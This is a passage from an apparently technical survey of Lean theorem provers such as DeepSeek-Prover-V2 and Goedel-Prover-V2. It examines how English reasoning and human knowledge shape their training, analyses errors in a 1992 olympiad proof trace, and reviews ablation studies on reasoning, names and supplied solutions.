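General models played a large part in choosing the problems Goedel-Prover-V2 practised on. When the prover failed on a problem, Qwen3-32B wrote easier versions in English, and when the prover succeeded, it wrote harder ones. To improve these variants, Qwen3-32B first tried to solve the original problem in English. A separate model then translated the variants into Lean. To train that translator, Lin and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write 50,000 formal statements, along with the reasoning behind each translation. Human know-how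 can therefore shape a prover through its practice problems, even when the prover never sees the English.

The researchers also had a purely formal way to make new problems. When a proof failed, a Lean command extracted the goals that were still open, and these became new theorems to practise on. Since an extracted goal may be false, they also added its negation.

Another of their methods bears directly on what the weights contain. Late in training, Goedel-Prover-V2 became better at solving a problem on the first attempt but worse at solving it in 32, because its attempts had become too similar. Lin and colleagues repaired this by averaging the model with its base:

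final weights = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ,

where θ₀ stands for the weights of the base model, θ for the weights after fine-tuning, and α is a number between 0 and 1. They did this after several stages of training. The repair brings back variety by moving the specialised prover part of the way towards the more general model it came from. It seems likely to preserve some knowledge that has nothing to do with Lean, though the miniF2F scores can't show whether it did.

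*Leanabell-Prover-V2*, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, starts from two provers that could already reason, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and a 7B version of Kimina-Prover. Ji and colleagues wanted these models to call Lean in the middle of their reasoning. They collected proofs from the two provers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the ones that failed, using Lean's error messages. Lean then checked the rewritten proofs. This produced at most about 7,000 examples per model, more than half of which contained a failed proof and its correction.

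The model was not trained to predict Lean's messages in these examples, because Lean itself supplies them at test time. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model mainly for proofs that compiled, with a smaller reward for correct formatting. A more detailed reward based on Lean's feedback did not work well. After brief reinforcement learning, the model derived from DeepSeek's prover called Lean on almost every problem. With 128 samples, the method improved the two provers' miniF2F scores by 2.0 and 3.2 percentage points.

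*Pythagoras-Prover*, from June 2026, extends the chain. For most of the training set, its developers sampled two proofs per theorem from Goedel-Prover-V2-32B and kept the ones that Lean accepted. The reasoning in these examples apparently comes from Goedel-Prover-V2 too. To save computing power, they limited each example to about 8,000 tokens. If the reasoning and proof together exceeded that limit, they kept only the proof. As a result, the model gets no English reasoning for many of the problems that took the most thinking.

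In a later stage, Pythagoras-Prover wrote proofs for altered versions of its training problems and then trained on them. Lean did not check these proofs, but the developers tested a random 2,000 afterwards and found that 87.8% were valid. They considered this error rate acceptable because the training set became much larger. Reinforcement learning from Lean's proof checks brought only modest gains, which they attribute to the quality of the earlier examples.

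The table shows where each prover's first examples of reasoning came from.

| Prover | Who wrote the reasoning | What the writer received |
|---|---|---|
| Lean-STaR | GPT-4 | A proof state and the correct tactic |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (671B) | DeepSeek-V3 | The theorem |
| Kimina-Prover Preview | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with added thinking from Kimi k1.5 | A finished informal proof and a finished formal proof |
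| Goedel-Prover-V2 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | The theorem, or a failed proof with Lean's errors |
| Leanabell-Prover-V2 | Mostly the two provers it started from, with corrected proofs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The theorem, or a failed proof with Lean's errors |
| Pythagoras-Prover | Apparently Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | The theorem |

The reasoning in Pythagoras-Prover thus derives from that of a general chat model, DeepSeek-V3, through two specialised provers. It is unclear how much of DeepSeek-V3's way of reasoning remains. At each step, Lean checks removed failed attempts and reinforcement learning changed the style, and Qwen3 introduced its own pretraining partway through.

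### How much information the verdicts carry

Lean's verdicts can add little information compared with written reasoning. In one iteration of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 attempts 256 problems 32 times each, so Lean returns 8,192 verdicts. Each verdict is yes or no and carries at most one bit, so the whole iteration returns at most 8,192 bits, or one kilobyte.

The real figure is usually lower, because a predictable verdict carries less than one bit. If Lean accepts a proof with probability p, its verdict carries on average

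H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This equals 1 when p is one half and about 0.47 when p is 10%. With a success rate of 10% on every problem, the iteration would return about 3,800 bits. This helps explain why developers select problems of medium difficulty. Leanabell-Prover-V2 trains on problems that it solves between one eighth and one half of the time, and Pythagoras-Prover keeps a problem only if between one and five of its eight attempts succeed.

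A reasoning trace can carry far more information than a verdict on a proof. The large DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model writes an average of 6,752 tokens per attempt on miniF2F when it reasons first. If a cold-start example has 5,000 tokens, and each token provides two bits that the model could not have predicted, the example would carry 10,000 bits, more than all the verdicts in one iteration can carry. Three hundred examples would carry 3 million bits, as much as the verdicts from at least 366 iterations. Both the token count and the bits per token are assumptions, and the second depends heavily on what the model already knows.

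This bound applies to text and does not measure knowledge. Most of the information in a trace concerns the choice of words, and a different wording of the same argument would be just as useful. DeepSeek-V3-Base could also have predicted much of what DeepSeek-V3 wrote, since the two share their pretraining. But a single verdict can be very useful if it shows that one of two strategies works. Given a short list of axioms and a great deal of computation, Minimo learned to choose the right variable for an induction, so a little outside information can lead to considerable skill.

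The calculation does support the narrower conclusion that yes-or-no verdicts can make a model use Bernoulli's inequality more often but can't supply the inequality or its usual name. The model must get those from text, or else rediscover the result and name it itself. If a prover's reasoning refers to named theorems and standard tricks, they almost certainly come from its pretraining, its worked examples or the library, not from the reward.

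Self-correction gives the model more information than a verdict alone, because the model also receives Lean's error messages. A message can name a missing lemma or show the proof state in which a tactic failed, but it contains only what Lean can derive from the file and the library.

### What the reward leaves open

In the basic form of this training, the reward depends only on the Lean code, so a correct explanation and a wrong one earn the same reward if they come before the same proof. If someone replaced all the English in an accepted attempt with nonsense but left the proof alone, the reward would still be 1.

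The English still affects whether the proof succeeds, because the model writes the proof after it and the earlier text changes which tactics are likely. A plan that rests on a false lemma will usually lead to a failed proof, so training makes that plan less likely. Sentences that regularly lead to valid proofs become more common. True mathematics is often the most helpful thing to write, but training favours it only as far as it helps the model write Lean, and does not correct errors that don't hurt the proof's chances.

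Lin and colleagues show a harmless error from Lean-STaR. One thought contains a wrong calculation, but the tactic that follows it, `nlinarith`, redoes the calculation correctly, and Lean accepts the proof. In the practice rounds, the researchers kept up to three different successful proofs of each theorem, along with the thoughts that went with them, so an attempt like this one could have entered the training data with the mistake intact.

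Other parts of the training keep the English recognisable. The model starts with a general model's command of the language, and the worked examples show it what reasoning should look like. A penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model would help preserve both the language and the style of reasoning, but Goedel-Prover-V2 and Pythagoras-Prover omit it to encourage exploration. Goedel-Prover-V2 also penalises attempts that run too long, which discourages long reasoning without checking whether it is true.

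Lean can't check reasoning written in English, so developers who wanted to reward correct reasoning directly would need people or another language model to grade it. Either could make mistakes that Lean's kernel would not.

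## What the reasoning traces contain

Ren and colleagues print one complete reasoning trace by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which is short enough to check by hand. The trace concerns the 1992 olympiad problem about integers 1 < p < q < r for which (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) divides pqr − 1.

### The English inside a formal input

The prover has to complete a Lean theorem named `imo_1992_p1`. In the input, a comment above the theorem states the same problem in English, and an instruction below the theorem requests a detailed proof plan before any Lean code.

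Lean ignores the English statement in the comment and would accept the theorem under any other name, but a language model reads both. The English statement lets the model use what it learned from textbooks and solutions without first working out what the Lean means. The name identifies the competition, year and problem, which is enough to look up a published solution. Researchers can rename the theorem to test whether the name matters.

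The theorem given to the prover also includes the answer, the triples (2, 4, 8) and (3, 5, 15), which contestants in 1992 had to find.

Other examples in the same appendix have this form. For example, the theorem `putnam_2007_b4` comes with the problem in English, which asks how many pairs of polynomials have certain properties. The Lean statement already contains the answer, 2ⁿ⁺¹.

### The plan for the olympiad problem

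The model begins by naming the quotient k, so that

pqr − 1 = k(p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1).

The trace gives a complete proof that k is less than 4, then returns to this bound several times. One of the later arguments relies only on the facts that (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) is at least 6 and that pqr − 1 is less than pqr, which don't imply the bound.

For each of the remaining values k = 1, 2 and 3, the model looks for solutions. When k is 2 or 3, it tries small values of p and rearranges the equation into a product. For k = 2 and p = 3, the equation becomes qr − 4q − 4r + 5 = 0. Adding 11 to both sides gives

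(q − 4)(r − 4) = 11.

Since 11 is prime and 3 < q < r, the only possibility is q = 5 and r = 15. For k = 3 and p = 2, the same method gives (q − 3)(r − 3) = 5, so q = 4 and r = 8. Competition solvers often call this method Simon's favourite factoring trick, though the model doesn't name it.

### Errors in the algebra

The plan is sound, and both solutions are correct. But several of the arguments that are supposed to exclude other solutions are wrong:

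- **k = 1.** The equation reduces to pq + pr + qr = p + q + r. The model says this is impossible because the left side is at least 4p + 4q + 4r. For p = 2, q = 3 and r = 4, the left side is 26 and the supposed lower bound is 36. Replacing each 4 with a 2 would make the argument correct.
- **k = 2, p = 4.** The model writes (2q − 3)(2r − 3) = 23. The correct equation is (2q − 6)(2r − 6) = 22. It still has no solution, because q is at least 5 and r at least 6, which makes the left side at least 24.
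- **k = 2, all p ≥ 4.** The model needs an upper limit for 2p + 2q + 2r − 7 and gives 6p − 1, on the grounds that q ≥ p + 1 and r ≥ p + 2. Those inequalities make the expression at least 6p − 1, so the argument proves nothing.
- **k = 3, p = 3.** The model writes (3q − 6)(4r − 8) = −47, where the right side should be 20. It then points out that the left side is at least 72. This excludes 20 as well as −47, so the contradiction still holds.

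When k = 2, the model could have ruled out all p ≥ 4 with the method it used to bound k. If p, q and r are at least 4, 5 and 6, then k is less than 4/3 · 5/4 · 6/5 = 2.

The model corrected the only error that would have changed the answer. For k = 3 and p = 2, it first dropped a term and concluded that there was no solution, which would have excluded the triple (2, 4, 8). It then wrote that "we need to revisit the case when p = 2", started again and found the triple. It gave no reason for going back, but it probably did so because its result lacked (2, 4, 8), which appears in the theorem. The other errors all led to true conclusions, so a comparison with the stated answer would not have exposed them.

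Phrases that sound like self-correction don't always mark an error. In the case k = 2, the model wrote a correct equation for (p − 2)(q − 2)(r − 2), followed it with "Wait, no", and then derived the same equation again.

### From the trace to the Lean proof

After this analysis, the model wrote a short summary, a formal sketch and a complete proof. The summary lists the three cases and their solutions but leaves out most of the algebra. The sketch omits both that algebra and the cases, but the complete proof includes the cases.

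| Case | In the trace | In the Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | False inequality | A new argument, which forces p = 2, q = 3 and r = 4 and then reaches a contradiction |
| k = 2, p = 2 | Correct, ending in 2q + 2r = 3 | The same equations |
| k = 2, p = 3 | Correct, ending in (q − 4)(r − 4) = 11 | The same equations |
| k = 2, p ≥ 4 | Wrong factoring and reversed inequality | One call to `nlinarith` |
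| k = 3, p = 2 | Wrong at first, then (q − 3)(r − 3) = 5 | The corrected equations |
| k = 3, p ≥ 3 | Wrong for p = 3, correct for p = 4, no real argument beyond that | One call to `nlinarith` |

For k = 2 and p = 3, the Lean code and the trace contain the same six equations in the same order. One of them is −qr + 4q + 4r − 5 = 0, which the model wrote before changing all the signs and which another author would probably have skipped. The code also splits (q − 4)(r − 4) = 11 into four cases, including negative factors that the trace ignores. It seems very likely that the model copied these equations from its English text and then added the details that Lean requires.

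None of the errors listed above reached the code, but the model may not have noticed them. Calling `nlinarith`, a tactic that searches for proofs of nonlinear inequalities, is a normal way to exclude large values of p, whether or not the English argument was correct. The example is also a successful proof, and an appendix would be unlikely to include one that Lean had rejected because the model copied a false equation into it.

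### Comments that nobody asked for

When DeepSeek-Prover-V2 writes Lean without reasoning first, the prompt only asks it to complete the code, but Ren and colleagues found that the 671-billion-parameter version often adds short English comments anyway. Their example is a problem from the 1963 olympiad:

cos(π/7) − cos(2π/7) + cos(3π/7) = 1/2.

The printed proof contains ten comments. One of them announces the triple angle identity for cosine, which the next lines use. Most of the others are vague, and the same sentence about using "the polynomial equation" appears four times. One comment mentions a quadratic equation, but the proof needs a cubic. If c stands for cos(π/7), the equation is

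8c³ − 4c² − 4c + 1 = 0.

This cubic holds because 3π/7 and 4π/7 add up to π and therefore have the same sine. The code includes this equality as a step, expands the sines and leaves the remaining algebra to `nlinarith`. The equality isn't in any of the comments, so someone reading only the comments would miss the main idea of the proof.

Without a reasoning stage, the large version writes an average of 762 tokens per miniF2F problem, compared with 443 for the 7-billion-parameter version. Ren and colleagues suggest that large models may do some reasoning implicitly and express it in comments. Comments may also be a habit that general models learn from the large amount of commented code in their training data. Stopping the model from writing comments and measuring how many proofs it loses would help separate these explanations. In the Draft, Sketch, and Prove experiments, sketches with comments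 led to slightly more proofs than those without, so comments can be useful.

*Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) describes a prover of the same name that produced formal proofs for five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. At each step, the prover reasons in hidden text and then writes Lean tactics with English comments. The hidden text is not available at later steps, so the comments carry earlier thinking forward.

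At the start of training, the team forced the model to write comments. Later, reinforcement learning alone kept them in almost all of its output, and the team concludes that the comments improve the search. This is plausible given their purpose, but the model had already learned the habit, and rewarding valid proofs does little to remove a harmless habit. Readers of Aristotle's proofs also see only the comments, which may leave out most of the reasoning.

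### What a trace can reveal about knowledge

The table compares several kinds of text in traces and comments with the three kinds of world knowledge: mathematical know-how, remembered solutions, and facts outside mathematics.

| Text | Example | Knowledge it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | Fixing p and factoring the equation | Know-how |
| Named result | The triple angle identity | Know-how, with a name learned from text or a library |
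| Reference to a publication | A Claude agent citing a numbered proposition in Wiles's paper on Fermat's Last Theorem | Remembered solution |
| Unproved guess | QwQ-32B's draft asserting f(1) = 1 in an olympiad problem | Know-how, or a remembered answer |
| Self-correction | Returning to the case p = 2 | None in particular |
| Remark about a step that Lean needs | A comment that the absolute value of q − 4 divides that of 11 | Know-how about writing Lean |

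Know-how is the easiest kind of knowledge to see, because the model has to write down the method it uses. Remembered solutions are harder to detect. In the 1992 trace, the model never mentions the olympiad, but its bound on k and its two factorings are the usual way to solve the problem. Its mistakes make it unlikely that it was reciting a published solution, though it could still have remembered the outline and filled in the algebra itself. That the model didn't mention a source is therefore weak evidence that it had not seen one.

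The style of a trace is also a poor guide to where the mathematics came from. When Wang and colleagues had a language model write English to match existing Lean proofs, they prompted it for "a mathematician's tone" and text "without any formal influences". A model trained on such text will sound like a mathematician even where the argument came from a Lean tactic.

The two olympiad examples from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 contain no facts from outside mathematics, but neither problem gives the model a reason to mention any, and most theorems don't either. If the input includes an English word problem about trains, the model may write about trains, but the Lean proof needs only the equations. A trace without outside facts is therefore very weak evidence that the weights don't contain them.

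### When a formal proof follows an argument

Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal (proof irrelevance), so it doesn't check whether a proof follows a particular English argument. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the theorem from Euclid's *Elements* that if two angles of a triangle are equal, so are the sides opposite them.

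Euclid assumes that one side is longer, cuts it down to the length of the other, and shows that part of the triangle would then equal the whole. A much shorter Lean proof compares the triangle with its own mirror image. Lean accepts that proof too, although nothing in it corresponds to Euclid's construction.

Mao and colleagues set out five conditions that a formal proof must meet to be faithful to an English one:

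1. The researchers divide the English proof into segments that cover all of it, in order.
2. Each segment makes a single claim, possibly with some assumptions.
3. The formal version of every claim and assumption has the same meaning as the English.
4. The formal claims appear in the same order as the English ones.
5. If a segment cites an earlier theorem, that theorem appears in the formal proof before the claim that needs it.

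A program can check the first, fourth and fifth conditions, but human experts have to judge the other two. Mao and colleagues describe the conditions as necessary but not sufficient. They doubt that perfect faithfulness is possible, because a formal proof has to fill gaps in the English one.

This method exposed at least 52 gaps in the proofs of the 92 propositions in the first three books of the *Elements*, and two citation errors in the English translation. A search that accepted any valid proof could easily have missed them.

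DeepSeek's proof of the 1992 problem fails these conditions because several claims in the trace have no counterpart in the code. Adding them wouldn't necessarily make Lean reject the proof. When k = 3 and p = 3, the assumptions contradict each other, which is what the model is trying to show. Anything follows from a contradiction, so once a prover had found it by other means, Lean would accept even the false equation (3q − 6)(4r − 8) = −47, though the proof wouldn't depend on it.

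A trace also contains abandoned attempts, unlike most published proofs. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) therefore applies two tests to traces made up of Lean tactics, proof states and backtracking steps. One checks whether the final proof is valid, and the other checks whether every step in the trace is valid, including those the model later abandoned. In a check of 82 reference traces that ended in a proof, every proof was valid, but one trace contained an invalid step in an abandoned branch.

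The missing term in the 1992 trace is an English example of the same thing, because the model later replaced that attempt. The model never withdrew the equation with −47.

When their dataset included an informal proof, the Harmonic Team used an automatic judge during training to compare it with the formal proof, and discarded formal proofs that did not match. DeepSeek's consistency reward only checked whether the planned lemmas appeared in the code. A judge can compare the arguments themselves, but it can make mistakes.

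### Translators that correct mistakes silently

A model can also correct a false claim while translating it into Lean, as Codex did with some of Minerva's flawed drafts. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) built a large test for this in *FaithformBench*. They took 1,179 solutions that language models had written and human experts had judged free of errors, and divided them into 12,784 reasoning steps. GPT-5.2 then made a copy of each step with a small change intended to make it false.

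The system under test translates both versions into Lean statements, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 tries to prove or refute each one. If the prover proves the translation of a false step, the system has probably silently corrected the error. If the prover refutes the translation of a correct step, the system has probably introduced an error.

In one example, the step assumes that 3ˣ = 5, and the altered copy changes 45 to 51. A translator from the Kimina project correctly treated x as a real number in the original but made it a natural number in the altered copy. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false conclusion follows from an impossible assumption.

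Cornish and colleagues combine the failures into a lower limit on the share of unfaithful translations:

½a + ½b + c.

Here a is the share of correct steps whose translation the prover refutes, b is the share of altered steps whose translation it proves, and c is the share of all inputs for which the translator produces no valid Lean statement. If these were 4%, 30% and 5%, at least 22% of the translations would be unfaithful. The true share could be higher, because the prover can't prove or refute every statement and a translation can change a step's meaning without changing whether it is true.

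All four translators fine-tuned for the task often corrected errors silently. The Goedel project's translator was the best of the four at translating correct steps, but it also silently corrected the most errors on the three hardest of the four datasets. Cornish and colleagues suspect that training to produce correct Lean encourages this. Four general chat models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did it much less. But they are also far larger than the fine-tuned models, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

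The altered steps seem reliable enough to support these conclusions. On average, three language models judged 97.8% of them to be false, and human reviewers of a sample of 219 agreed with GPT-5.2's judgement 95.9% of the time.

The researchers also repeated the test on the fine-tuned translators with simple automatic edits, such as changing a number. On the harder datasets, the prover could then prove a larger share of the altered steps after Goedel translated them, an increase of about 9 to 11 percentage points. Cornish and colleagues think these errors were easier for the translator to detect and correct. But such edits sometimes leave a statement true, as when "17 is odd" becomes "13 is odd", and this would also raise the share.

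These results concern translators, which are supposed to preserve the claim they are given. A prover that writes its own plan doesn't have to preserve it, and correcting a mistake while writing the Lean code is useful if the aim is a valid proof. Researchers could use the same method to test a prover directly by inserting an error into its trace, letting it continue from there, and checking whether the error appears in the code.

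### When English guidance gets in the way

The 1992 proof reuses whole passages from its trace, but English written by someone else can be less useful to a prover. *FormalMATH* (2025) compared three prompts on two versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, with up to 3,200 samples per problem. The first prompt asked for Lean alone, the second asked the model to reason first, and the third also supplied an English solution. The models did better with their own reasoning than with the added solution. In one failed proof, the English outline had the right goal but left out parameters and case distinctions that Lean's tactics needed.

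*MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difficulty on 321 undergraduate and graduate problems from 13 areas of mathematics. Hints in English improved the results of general chat models but could make specialised provers worse. This is likely because specialised provers have learned to work from plans in their own style, with Lean-specific details, and have had little training on explanations from other sources. The paper also reports that models often find a promising approach but can't turn it into a valid Lean proof.

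English guidance can also be wrong without harming the proof. *Steering LLMs for Formal Theorem Proving* (2025) describes a way to change a model's internal activity so that it uses more natural-language information. It notes that the model sometimes writes correct tactics even when that information is partly incorrect or misleading, and leaves the explanation to future work. In the 1992 trace, the algebra was wrong, but what the Lean proof needed was the division into cases, which was correct.

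## Experiments on how much world knowledge contributes

Traces show some of the knowledge a prover uses, but not how many proofs it could no longer find without that knowledge. A language model stripped of everything it learned from human text would not work at all, so researchers change things that are easier to control, such as the written reasoning, the names in a theorem or the material in the prompt.

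### Removing the written reasoning

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 can write Lean directly or after reasoning in English. The table gives the scores Ren and colleagues report on the miniF2F test problems. Each version uses the same weights in both modes.

| Version | Reasons first? | Tokens per attempt | 1 attempt | 32 attempts | 1,024 attempts | 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 671B | Yes | 6,752 | 61.9% | 82.4% | 86.6% | 88.9% |
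| 671B | No | 762 | 59.5% | 73.8% | 76.7% | 78.3% |
| 7B | Yes | 4,489 | 58.6% | 75.6% | 79.9% | 82.0% |
| 7B | No | 443 | 55.5% | 68.0% | 73.2% | 75.0% |

With 32 attempts, reasoning raises the 671B version's score by 8.6 percentage points, or about 21 of the 244 problems. The 7B version with reasoning scores slightly higher than the 671B version without it.

A reasoned attempt by the large version is almost nine times as long as an unreasoned one, so comparing equal numbers of attempts favours reasoning. It is fairer to compare the total amount of text. For each problem, 32 reasoned attempts take

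32 × 6,752 ≈ 216,000 tokens

and 1,024 unreasoned attempts take

1,024 × 762 ≈ 780,000 tokens.

Attempts with reasoning solve 82.4% of the problems, compared with 76.7% for attempts without reasoning, and use less than a third as much text. Even 8,192 attempts per problem without reasoning, which total about 6.2 million tokens, solve only 78.3%.

With very few tokens, it is probably better to skip the reasoning. One attempt with reasoning solves 61.9% of the problems. About nine attempts without reasoning would use the same number of tokens and probably solve a percentage in the high sixties, judging by the scores for one attempt and for 32. Reasoning seems to matter most on problems that the model almost never solves without it, even in many attempts.

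The large version also benefits from reasoning on harder problems. With 1,024 attempts, it solves 37.1% of ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook problems, with reasoning and 31.2% without. On PutnamBench, it solves 49 of 658 problems with reasoning and 16 without. The 7B version does worse with reasoning on PutnamBench, solving 11 problems with it and 23 without. Ren and colleagues found that the 7B version often used one unusual technique for handling the sizes of finite sets, so this reversal may have little to do with reasoning in general.

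The reasoning mode has advantages that don't depend on English. Each token gives the model another pass through the network, and the model can use what it has already written, so a long trace in any language allows more sequential computation. Comparing total tokens doesn't remove this advantage, because 1,024 short attempts can't build on one another. The reasoning mode was also trained further with reinforcement learning. To separate these effects from that of English, researchers could train both modes equally and let the one without English write equally long intermediate steps in Lean.

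Switching off the reasoning also leaves the model's mathematical knowledge in its weights. The large version still solves 73.8% of the problems, and it can use that knowledge while it writes Lean, much as Codex could write useful sketches without a draft. The 8.6-point difference measures only the benefit of writing the reasoning down, so the total contribution of human text could be far larger.

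### Removing the need for a formal proof

Ren and colleagues also compared the prover with the chat model DeepSeek-V3 on 15 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. DeepSeek-V3 worked in English and only had to find the answer. It wrote 16 responses to each problem, and the most common answer was right for 8 of the 15. The prover received the correct answers as part of the Lean statements and had to prove them. With 512 attempts per problem, it proved 6 when it reasoned first and 2 when it didn't.

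The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 paper takes the scores of 8 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for the prover as a sign that the gap between informal and formal reasoning is narrowing. But the two tasks are quite different. The prover is given the answer, which helps it, while DeepSeek-V3 gets credit for a correct number even if its argument is wrong.

DeepSeek-V3 and the prover share their pretraining, so if DeepSeek-V3 can solve a problem in English and the prover can't prove the answer, missing world knowledge is unlikely to be the reason. The difficulty is more likely to be writing a complete argument in Lean.

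Other failed proofs fit this explanation. Yuan and colleagues trace many of them to a missing step, an unsuitable tactic or a lemma that doesn't exist. In one example from *MathCoPilot* (2026), a paper about an interactive system for mathematical research, three general models identified the right method for estimating an integral, but each of their Lean files still contained a `sorry`.

### Removing familiar names

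A language model can recognize arithmetic from names such as `add` and `succ`. *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) tested how much provers depend on such names, using 68 problems from the Natural Number Game, which builds arithmetic from a few axioms. The models could use only the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems in the prompt, along with basic tactics such as rewriting and induction. They could not use Mathlib or powerful tactics such as `linarith`.

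Li then scrambled the names of the definitions, operators, axioms and theorems to make the Obfuscated Natural Number Game. A noise level λ between 0 and 1 sets the probability of replacing each character:

P = λ^2.5.

At a noise level of λ = 0.2, the program replaces less than 2% of characters, so most names remain readable. It replaces about 28% at 0.6 and every character at 1. It also inserts and deletes some characters. Li tested five models at six noise levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and asked for each proof five times at each level. Every reply had to include an English plan as well as the Lean code.

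Li used analysis of variance, a standard test for differences between group averages. The test's p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if the noise level had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

| Model | p-value for accuracy | p-value for response time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0242 | 0.0004 |
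| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0001 | Below 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.1573 | Below 0.0001 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0863 | 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 0.3077 | Below 0.0001 |

Of the five models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 became significantly less accurate, while the three that Li classes as reasoning models did not. All five took significantly longer to respond.

The test can't establish Li's conclusion that the reasoning models kept the same accuracy, because with only five runs at each noise level, it could easily miss a small drop. To show that accuracy stayed practically the same, Li would have to decide how large a drop is negligible, say two percentage points, and show that the data rule out anything larger. The difference between the two groups of models also needs a direct test, because a p-value below the usual threshold for GPT-4o and above it for GPT-5 doesn't show that GPT-4o's accuracy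 dropped more.

The longer response times are also hard to interpret. Li suggests that the models had to search harder or reconstruct the problem's logic. But random strings usually take more tokens to write than familiar words, which could slow a model down even if it found the proof just as easily.

Scrambling the names also leaves the structure of arithmetic intact. For example, the rules for addition are

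a + 0 = a and a + succ(b) = succ(a + b).

With made-up names, they might become

a ◇ k = a and a ◇ w(b) = w(a ◇ b).

Anyone who knows the original rules can guess that k is zero, w adds one and ◇ is addition. Being allowed to use induction is another clue. Li acknowledges this problem but reports that no model translated the names back or mentioned Peano's axioms, the standard axioms of arithmetic. This is weak evidence that the models didn't recognise arithmetic, because a model can recognise a pattern without mentioning it. For example, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used a well-known factoring trick in its trace for the 1992 olympiad problem without naming it.

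Partly scrambled names sometimes reduce accuracy more than completely random ones, and Li suggests that the remaining clues may mislead models. Yuan and colleagues describe a similar problem in ordinary proofs, where models invent lemma names that sound as if they belong to mathlib.

The results suggest that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 doesn't need familiar names to prove simple facts about arithmetic. They are weaker evidence on whether it needs know-how learned from people, such as when to use induction. The problems are also unusually easy for a test of world knowledge, since Minimo solved some levels of the same game without any human text.

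### Adding a solution in English

If provers lacked mathematical ideas, giving them a solution in English should help a great deal. The *FormalMATH* comparison of three prompts bears on this. On 425 problems, with 3,200 attempts at each, the two versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 scored as follows:

| Prompt | Trained on examples only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Lean only | 47.0% | 49.8% |
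| The model's own reasoning | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Reasoning with a supplied solution | 49.2% | 51.2% |

Both versions did better with a supplied solution than with no reasoning, and they solved only about six and two fewer problems, respectively, than they did with their own reasoning. The researchers therefore overstate the result when they describe it as an inverse relationship between guidance and success.

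The researchers also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Adding the solutions raised average perplexity from 1.93 to 5.07, which fits the idea that the prover works best with plans in its own style.

Some of the solutions may also have been wrong. The failed proof printed in the paper concerns the theorem that x³ + y⁴ = 7 has no integer solutions. The supplied argument tries to derive a contradiction from remainders after division by 7. But x = y = 0 gives a sum of 0, which has the same remainder as 7, so there is no contradiction. The researchers blame the failure on missing detail, but adding detail would not make this argument valid. When the model did its own reasoning, it used division by 13. Cubes then leave remainders of 0,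 1, 5, 8 or 12 and fourth powers leave 0, 1, 3 or 9. No pair adds up to 7 or 20, so the sum can't equal 7, and Lean accepted the proof.

English seems to help more when a capable general model writes it. In *MathCoPilot*, three general models tried 21 FormalMATH problems with and without first writing an English proof. With the English proof, the Gemini and GPT models each solved three more problems, and Claude Opus solved four more. *MechMath* (2026), whose system splits theorems into subgoals, reports a similar benefit on four Putnam problems. An informal proof only added work on A1, the easiest, but the system couldn't prove A2 without one. These samples are tiny, though the results agree with Numina-Lean-Agent's large gain from its informal prover. In all of these systems, writing the English also takes extra computation.

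*AutoformBench* (2026) tested a different source of English, the textbook each theorem came from. Experts had already written the Lean statements and definitions for 341 tasks. Claude Opus tried to prove each theorem twice, once with the relevant textbook material and once without it.

| | Solved without the textbook | Not solved without the textbook |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved with the textbook** | 198 | 6 |
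| **Not solved with the textbook** | 2 | 135 |

Opus consulted the textbook on 323 of the tasks but solved only four more with it than without it. It solved six tasks only with the textbook and two only without it. If the textbook made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 29% of the time. In some cases, Opus found a different argument on its own, including one using generalized eigenspaces that was easier to write in Lean.

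Textbook mathematics may still matter. Opus had very likely learned much of this material in training, so it could still use it after the book was removed. The experts' definitions also contained some of the book's mathematics. A network trained without any mathematics might depend on the textbook completely.

### Adding a map of mathematics

In *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?*, Nabi, Vogl and Nabi (2026) tested whether a reference work helps provers that already have some mathematical knowledge. They asked three general models for the basic theorems and definitions of an undergraduate course and kept 364 that exist in mathlib. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe the relation, if any, between the two items in each of the 364 × 363 = 132,132 ordered pairs. This produced a graph with 9,434 links. A link might record that one theorem generalises another, or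 that two theorems in different fields are analogous.

For each problem, the model selected five relevant items from the graph, and a program added their neighbours. The researchers compared this graph material with a list of mathlib entries found by matching names, with both together, and with no added material. The models were two general Qwen3 models, the two versions of Goedel-Prover-V2 built from them, and Sonnet 4.6. Each had 32 attempts in a row at each problem, using Lean's error messages to revise its previous attempt. The table shows how many of the 488 miniF2F problems each model solved.

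| Model | Nothing added | Graph | Mathlib entries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33 | 35 | 31 | 36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 | 48 | 62 | 46 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 205 | 219 | 204 | 205 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 237 | 234 | 235 | 208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 365 | 358 | 359 | 366 |

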